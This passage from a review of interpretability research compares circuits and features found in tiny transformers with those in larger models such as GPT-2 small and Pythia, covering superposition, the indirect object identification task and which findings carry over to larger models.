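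Anthropic researchers had earlier seen a possible sign of the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many connections join features that were never active together across millions of tokens. The researchers suggested that these connections were interference weights but did not test their effect on the loss. The measurements that Turner and colleagues used would take too much compute in a model of that size. There is good evidence for superposition in large models, but the causal evidence for interference weights still comes from small ones.

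### Indirect object identification

In the indirect object identification task, which Sun and Toneva used to compare models, a sentence about John and Mary ends with "John gave a drink to" and the answer is *Mary*. Researchers worked out the mechanism in GPT-2 small before they built a tiny version. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that *John* occurs twice, and others use this to steer attention away from *John*. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name, *Mary*, to the output.

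*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduced the task to six names and two templates, which give 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 possible sequences. Each sequence contains two names and then repeats one, and the model must predict the other. A one-layer model with a single head narrowed the answer to the two names in the sequence but could not identify which was correct. With two heads, it was right every time.

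The fixed positions allow a very short solution, which is to add the first two names and subtract the third (John + Mary − John = Mary). One head cannot both add and subtract, because it applies the same matrix to every name it attends to. The trained model did something similar with two heads. One head's output was roughly *correct* + *incorrect* and the other's was roughly *correct* − *incorrect*, so the incorrect name cancelled out.

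This solution would not work in GPT-2 because English sentences do not keep names in fixed positions. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be needlessly complex because the models must perform many tasks at once. That is possible, but the two models were also solving different problems. The tiny model saw all 60 sequences in every training batch, so its perfect score does not show that it had learned a general rule.

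Adhikari also trained a model with two layers and one head per layer. It solved the task differently, with the second layer using information the first had collected. The circuit therefore depended on the architecture, even on a task with only 60 sequences.

The circuit in GPT-2 small has not proved universal either. Earlier work reported that Pythia models use a different circuit, and Baherwani and colleagues found that most seeds of about GPT-2 small's size cannot do the task at all. In one Pythia run that did learn it, a head shifted much of its attention from *John* to *Mary* as the model learned the task. That head resembles a name-mover head, so this part of the circuit may be more general than the whole.

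### What the cases have in common

| Finding in tiny models | Result in larger models | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads match and copy | Present, in more than one version | Strong that they exist, moderate that they drive most in-context learning |
| Skills appear suddenly, depending on the seed | Holds for several simple skills | Good up to 410 million parameters, little above that |
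| Numbers lie on circles and add by rotation | Circles present, with decimal periods | Strong for the features, moderate for the algorithm |
| Features share dimensions | Large dictionaries of interpretable features | Good for superposition, weak for interference weights |
| Two heads identify the indirect object | Different circuits | Good evidence against the same circuit |

The kinds of computation found in small models carried over best when larger models had to solve the same underlying problem. For example, matching and copying help predict any text with repeated phrases, whether the model has two layers or forty. By contrast, the two-head solution for indirect objects depended on fixed positions, which ordinary sentences do not have.

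Training data also influences which features larger models learn, which explains some of their differences from tiny models. A network trained to add modulo 113 can learn almost any frequencies, whereas decimal text favours periods of 2, 5 and 10. The specific frequencies therefore did not carry over, but the general prediction that the number system shapes the features held when Fu and colleagues changed the base.

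Findings about training dynamics have carried over less consistently. String repetition appeared abruptly in Pythia, as some skills do in tiny models. But Fu and colleagues found that periodic number features developed smoothly during pretraining, without the sudden generalisation seen in grokking.

Neither the exact circuits nor the positions of particular heads carried over in any of these cases. Timing during training was similar only among closely related models, such as the ones Olsson and colleagues trained on the same data in the same order. In Pythia, the step at which string repetition appeared varied even between runs of the same size, so researchers could hardly have predicted it from a tiny model trained on other data.
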